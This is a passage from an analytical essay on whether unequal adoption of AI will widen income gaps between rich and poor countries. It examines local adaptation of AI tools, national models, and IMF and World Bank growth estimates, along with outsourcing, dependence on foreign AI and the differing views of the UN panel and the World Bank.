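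The argument for adapting AI tools to local conditions is based on cases where tools failed in new places. In Thailand, a Google AI system that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training images. Slow internet connections also increased upload times from seconds to more than a minute. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. The World Bank points out that removing one obstacle often exposes another.

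Adapting AI to local needs can be cheap. Developers can connect an existing model to local documents, as Buenos Aires did for a WhatsApp chatbot that guides residents through more than 1,300 government procedures. Language data can also be inexpensive. In Malawi, agreements with media companies and public agencies increased the supply of good Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of under $10 an hour.

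"Small AI" tools are designed around the technology people already have. Some run on a phone without an internet connection, such as Nuru, which diagnoses crop diseases from photographs of leaves. Others use a large model in a data centre but reach people through calls or texts. Ask Viamo Anything, for example, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so its users need neither a smartphone nor the ability to read. In low-income countries 63% of adults own a mobile phone, more than twice the share of people who use the internet, but tools that rely on phones would still leave out over a third of adults.

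One of the best results comes from Ghana, where a mathematics tutor called Rori, which works by text message, produced gains equal to nearly a year of learning for about $5 per student, with two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. But strong evidence is rare. The World Bank cites a review of 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, of which only 17 gave causal evidence on frontline care in low-resource settings. Small models also do worse on complex or open-ended tasks. If people in poor countries get a crop adviser while people in rich countries get an assistant that can do most office work, small AI will narrow the gap in access but leave much of the gap in use. Companies may not supply even the crop adviser without public funding, because the people who would benefit most are the least able to pay for it.

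Field researchers put more weight on the organisations that use AI. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report for the US think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg draw on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. They argue that the gap between what AI can do and what it does in practice matters more than progress at the frontier, and they point to scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions. They recommend fitting AI better into existing workflows and social structures. The Atlantic Council, another US think tank, similarly attributes the difficulty of turning promising demonstrations into lasting systems to factors such as procurement, training and data rather than to missing technology.

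This mostly agrees with the World Bank's evidence, and the Thai clinics are a good example. The difference is in emphasis, because surveys that ask firms why they don't use AI will identify lack of knowledge and cost, while case studies of projects already under way will reveal later problems. Neither method can measure how much of the gap between countries each obstacle explains.

### National models and computing

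Some countries want to build AI as well as adapt it. *An Open Door*, from the US think tank CSIS, reports a fear among developing countries that they will fall into a new form of digital colonialism unless they can adapt existing models or build their own. A technical argument for building them is that models trained mainly on Latin scripts tend to break other scripts into many small fragments and can lose meaning as a result, which adding local documents does not fix.

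Of the examples the World Bank describes, India has gone furthest in developing its own AI models. Its government gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months, and in February 2026 Sarvam launched two large models trained entirely in India. Latin American institutions chose a cheaper option and built Latam-GPT on an open model from Meta.

It is unclear whether national models raise adoption. The strongest evidence that they do comes from China, where use rose after DeepSeek released its chatbot. But ChatGPT is not available in China, so DeepSeek met a demand that existing chatbots already meet elsewhere. South Korea's surge in use followed the release of an American model. If leading companies keep improving their models in smaller languages, independence will be a stronger reason to build national models than adoption. The most likely exceptions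 are languages whose speakers have little money to spend.

The case for building national computing capacity to raise adoption is weaker still. Local data centres can make AI tools respond faster and support local developers, but most people and firms can use models hosted abroad over the internet. The World Bank warns that without skilled workers, start-ups and affordable energy, local computing capacity can end up underused. In a country where less than half the population has electricity, power lines and cheaper phones would probably get more people using AI than a data centre would.

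## Whether unequal use makes countries more unequal

The argument that unequal AI use will drive countries apart has three premises:

1. Using AI raises people's output and skill.
2. Countries that use AI more gain more from it.
3. Nothing offsets that advantage.

Richer countries will pull further ahead in income and in what their workers and institutions can do if AI helps with many tasks, heavier use brings larger national gains, and nothing offsets those gains. There is good evidence for the first claim. The second rests mostly on models rather than measured growth, and the third is too strong.

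### Do people in poorer countries gain from AI?

Bengio and colleagues report that AI usually raises productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies of particular tasks and by 15–30% in most workplace experiments. But according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and economic studies lean towards large firms and formal jobs.

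In a 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. That was more than a typical year's progress, although students learn little in a typical year where schools are weak. This is one of the better results from a poor country, but Google was testing its own product, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gain lasts.

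Stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone, much as the AI adviser in Kenya helped businesses that were already doing well. In some narrower jobs, however, the weakest workers gain most. In one study that the World Bank cites, an AI navigation system cut the productivity gap between high- and low-skill taxi drivers by 14%. Following a suggested route takes less judgement than deciding whether a piece of advice fits a shop.

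AI can raise people's output without improving their skills. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after working with it for several months. A country with few specialists might accept that loss of skill, since the alternative is often no diagnosis at all, but its clinics would then depend on AI.

The evidence on health is limited. Only about 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care, and the World Bank warns that few AI health projects have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness. The United Nations panel partly credits an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment.

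### The IMF's growth estimate

The 2026 safety report's claim that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) simulates AI's effect on the world economy over ten years. Its model divides each region's economy into three sectors: an AI-intensive sector, which includes finance and computing; other tradable goods, such as crops and manufactures; and non-tradable services, such as health care. Given an assumed productivity gain for each sector, the model calculates how investment, trade and prices respond.

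The size of each region's productivity gain follows from a formula, which can be written relative to the United States:

regional gain = US gain × (regional exposure × regional preparedness) ÷ (US exposure × US preparedness) × access

Exposure here is the share of workers in occupations with above-median exposure to AI. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 everywhere in the main scenarios, meaning that no country faces limits on AI technology. For the US, Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI raises productivity by 1.5% over ten years in a low scenario and 4.3% in a high one. GDP then rises as follows:

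| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high scenario | Low scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

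(The study's introduction gives slightly higher US figures, 5.6% and 1.9%.)

"More than twice" slightly overstates the difference, since the US gains twice as much as the low-income group and Europe only about 1.6 times as much. The low-income group also includes Nigeria and Bangladesh, which are usually classed as lower-middle-income countries. The claim fits the numbers better if it also covers the "rest of the world", a residual group of mainly low-income countries.

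A bigger limitation is that the study doesn't test whether countries that use AI more gain more. Cerutti and colleagues assume that gains rise with exposure and preparedness, and their formula contains no data on how many people use AI. The US therefore gains twice as much as the low-income group in both scenarios, regardless of the size of AI's effect.

The projected divergence is also small. If average income in the US is 20 times that of a poor country, gains of 5.4% in the US and 2.7% in the poor country would raise the ratio to about 20.5 after ten years. An ordinary difference in growth of half a percentage point a year would raise it more.

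In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues halve access to AI for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China. GDP gains there fall by about one percentage point on average, and the US then gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. In a third scenario, they raise each poorer country's preparedness to that of the best-prepared country in its group, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because exposure still differs.

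A Bank for International Settlements working paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), also concludes that advanced economies will probably gain more in the short run. It covers 56 economies and 16 industries. Because it too combines industries' exposure with countries' readiness, the two results support this conclusion less strongly than two independent measurements would.

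### The World Bank's growth estimates

The World Bank takes adoption into account directly. Its method, which the economist Daron Acemoglu pioneered for AI, multiplies the savings on individual tasks by those tasks' weight in the economy:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

For the US, Acemoglu assumes that firms will profitably automate 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of the labour cost of each. Since labour makes up 57% of costs, these assumptions imply that productivity will rise by about 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same approach but assume 30% of tasks and a 40% saving, which gives a rise of 6.8%. The two estimates of AI's overall effect therefore differ almost tenfold, even without comparing countries.

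The World Bank extended this approach to 52 countries and estimated that productivity gains would be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in emerging and developing ones. Lower adoption accounted for two-thirds of the difference and lower exposure for the rest. This is the most direct support for the claim that unequal use causes unequal gains. But the estimate holds only if current exposure and adoption persist, and adoption is rising in both groups. It also assumes that the same amount of use is equally valuable in every country.

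That last assumption could be wrong in either direction. On Microsoft's latest averages, each user in the Global South would have to gain about 1.8 times as much as each user in the North for the two groups to gain equally overall. Firms in six developing countries told the World Bank that they expected AI to raise their productivity by 11% in three years, while US firms expected 7%, a ratio of about 1.6. These are forecasts from formal businesses, not measured gains, but a difference of that size in gains per user could offset much of the gap in use. If poor management or slow internet instead causes users in the South to gain less than users in the North, the gap in gains would be wider than the gap in use.

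The World Bank also projects potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises annual potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. Poorer economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. These figures are for total output, and population is growing faster in many poorer countries, so the lead in income per person would be smaller. In the least optimistic scenario, growth in advanced economies rises by 0.1 percentage points, and AI would barely affect how fast poorer countries catch up.

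This evidence suggests that, for developing countries as a group, AI is more likely to slow the narrowing of income gaps than to reverse it. But an average that includes China and India can hide poor countries that were already falling behind, and AI could leave them further behind.

The World Bank sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries, partly because it projects that the adoption gap between high-income and other countries will widen from 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035. It also projects that adoption in low- and middle-income countries will increase more than tenfold. Adoption in high-income countries can grow about fourfold at most, since it must start at 24% or more and cannot exceed 100%. The ratio between the two groups' adoption rates would therefore fall by more than half while the percentage-point gap nearly doubled. These changes are compatible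 with a widening income gap, but they don't establish that it will widen.

### What people use AI for

Even if countries adopted AI at the same rate, some could gain more than others because people use it differently. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report found that coding makes up a larger share of Claude use in countries that use Claude less. In India, for example, coding made up over half of use, compared with about a third worldwide. People in low-use countries were also more likely to hand Claude a whole task, while those in high-use countries were more likely to work with it step by step, even after Anthropic accounted for the mix of tasks.

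Handing whole tasks to Claude might raise output more because it saves more time, while working step by step probably teaches the user more. People may also hand over whole tasks just because of the work they do. Where few people use Claude, a large share of users may be programmers with well-defined jobs to give it.

Daepp and Slaughter's May 2026 study of Microsoft's free chatbot, by contrast, found that people in poorer countries tended to use it for schoolwork. The two results are compatible because a free general chatbot and a model popular with programmers attract different people. Neither dataset includes later earnings or exam results, so we can't tell from them which countries gain more from each conversation.

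In the US, 42% of firms with at least 20 workers use AI agents or automate processes with AI, compared with 14% in the developing countries that the World Bank surveyed. Among smaller firms, the rates are 14% in the US and 8% in the developing countries. The gap among larger firms probably matters more for national productivity than the gap in how many people have tried a chatbot, because larger firms can spread a successful system across many workers.

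### What could offset the advantage

AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in poorer countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The gap is much smaller for jobs in which AI could meaningfully raise productivity, which make up 16.2% of jobs in poorer countries and 18.7% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's August press release for its *World Development Report* (World Bank, 2026). Poorer countries therefore have about 3.6 jobs that could become more productive for each job at risk, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries.

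Those ratios are encouraging for workers but less so for national income. If a bank replaces half its clerks with software, the clerks lose, but the country produces more once they find other work. Poorer countries have fewer jobs to automate, which protects their workers but limits how much automation can raise output.

So far, the evidence suggests that workers in the Global South face less disruption. The World Bank cites a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies. After ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs that AI can easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries, but the effect elsewhere was small and statistically insignificant. However, online advertisements cover poorer countries badly.

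The shortage of experts in poorer countries is probably a stronger reason for optimism. An AI system could give people medical advice they would never otherwise get where there are almost no doctors, while it makes a good service only slightly faster where there are plenty. Patients would still need medicines and someone to treat them. Much of the benefit would appear in health and learning before it appeared in GDP, so growth models can leave it out.

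Latecomers may also get better models for less money. Cerutti and colleagues point to DeepSeek, which trained an advanced model at much lower cost than its rivals, and to M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system that reached people who had never had a bank branch nearby. New firms can build their work around AI from the start and avoid an expensive reorganisation. But cheap access may not last. The World Bank reports that open models have made up a steadily shrinking share of notable new models since 2020.

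Some gains also reach countries through trade, whether or not people there use AI. Cerutti and colleagues' formula gives low-income countries a productivity gain about 27% as large as the American one when the paper's exposure figures are weighted by each sector's share of output. Yet in their model, GDP in low-income countries rises half as much as in the US, presumably because cheaper imports and new investment spread some of the benefit. The model also predicts that the dollar will lose value against poorer countries' currencies, as AI makes American services such as health care and education cheaper. That would narrow income gaps measured at market exchange rates.

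Countries can also earn money from AI hardware. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of the world's exports of goods that the World Trade Organization counts as enabling AI. Among developing countries, China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand export the most of these goods, so the trade helps manufacturing economies much more than the poorest ones.

### Lost outsourcing work

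Several countries have used outsourced service work as a route out of poverty, and AI could close it off. Outsourced business services employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. If American companies can automate that work at home, the Philippines could lose an important source of growth even if only a small percentage of its jobs are at risk. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

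There are early signs of this in South Asia, where monthly job listings have fallen by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. Hiring slowed more at multinational companies' local branches than at purely local firms, which fits the idea that companies operating in several countries can move or automate work more easily. But the fall in listings doesn't show how many people lost jobs.

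The World Bank cites conflicting studies of AI's effect on offshoring more broadly. Some find an increase, some find no effect, and others find a decline in work on online platforms. Better machine translation could also help workers in poor countries sell services to customers whose language they don't speak. The risk is serious for countries that specialise in routine office work, but it is too early to conclude that AI will end services-led growth.

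### Dependence and delay

Countries that use foreign AI may have to share the gains with its owners. A few companies dominate the supply of chips, cloud computing and leading models, and the United Nations panel warns that this concentration can let them charge high prices. The concentration could also reduce tax revenue in countries that rely on taxing wages, if income shifts from local workers to foreign companies. Cerutti and colleagues use a model without foreign ownership, so their results omit profits sent abroad and may overstate what poorer countries keep.

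Unequal use of AI is most likely to cause lasting inequality if people and firms learn by using it. Firms that already used technologies such as cloud computing adopted generative AI at much higher rates, which suggests that experience with one technology helps with the next. Use also produces data on where software fails, so a company with millions of English-speaking customers learns far more about how its software performs in English than in Hausa. According to the World Bank, the share of jobs requiring AI skills in the first half of 2025 was more than five times higher in high-income than in middle-income countries.

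A World Bank model of Poland's economy suggests that the gains lost by adopting AI late "cannot be recovered later". This could refer only to output lost during the delay, or also to lower output afterwards. A country that waits five years certainly loses the extra output it could have had in those years, but it falls permanently behind only if its output also stays lower afterwards. Better AI models and other countries' experience could prevent that. Poland is also a high-income country with good infrastructure, so the losses from waiting may be quite different in Malawi. The case for permanent divergence depends on how large the advantage of starting early is, which nobody has yet shown.

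### The UN panel and the World Bank

The United Nations panel warned in its July 2026 report that AI may narrow skill gaps within tasks while widening gaps between firms and countries, and that access alone doesn't produce equal benefits. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the safety report, so the two reports are not fully independent. The panel's findings are preliminary, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

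The World Bank sounds much more hopeful. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI "a lifeline" for developing economies, and the Bank says in a press release that AI could let them do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Its own income projections are far more modest. Even in its most optimistic growth scenario, developing economies would be only about 8% richer after ten years than without AI, or roughly two years ahead. The claim is more plausible for services such as medical advice, and the Bank makes it conditional on governments first closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

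Separating absolute gains from relative ones resolves much of this disagreement. AI can make poor countries much better off even as they fall further behind rich ones, just as a farmer whose harvest improves is better off even if incomes in California rise faster. This is why the World Bank can recommend AI so strongly while predicting that it will increase inequality.

The World Bank and the United Nations panel differ more on control. The World Bank favours adapting existing tools, while the panel worries that countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services will have little say over safeguards or how well the tools suit local needs. The panel estimates that the US had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Open-weight models offer some protection, because their developers cannot revoke access to copies that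 a country already holds. A health service that relies on a closed foreign model has no such protection if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the model.
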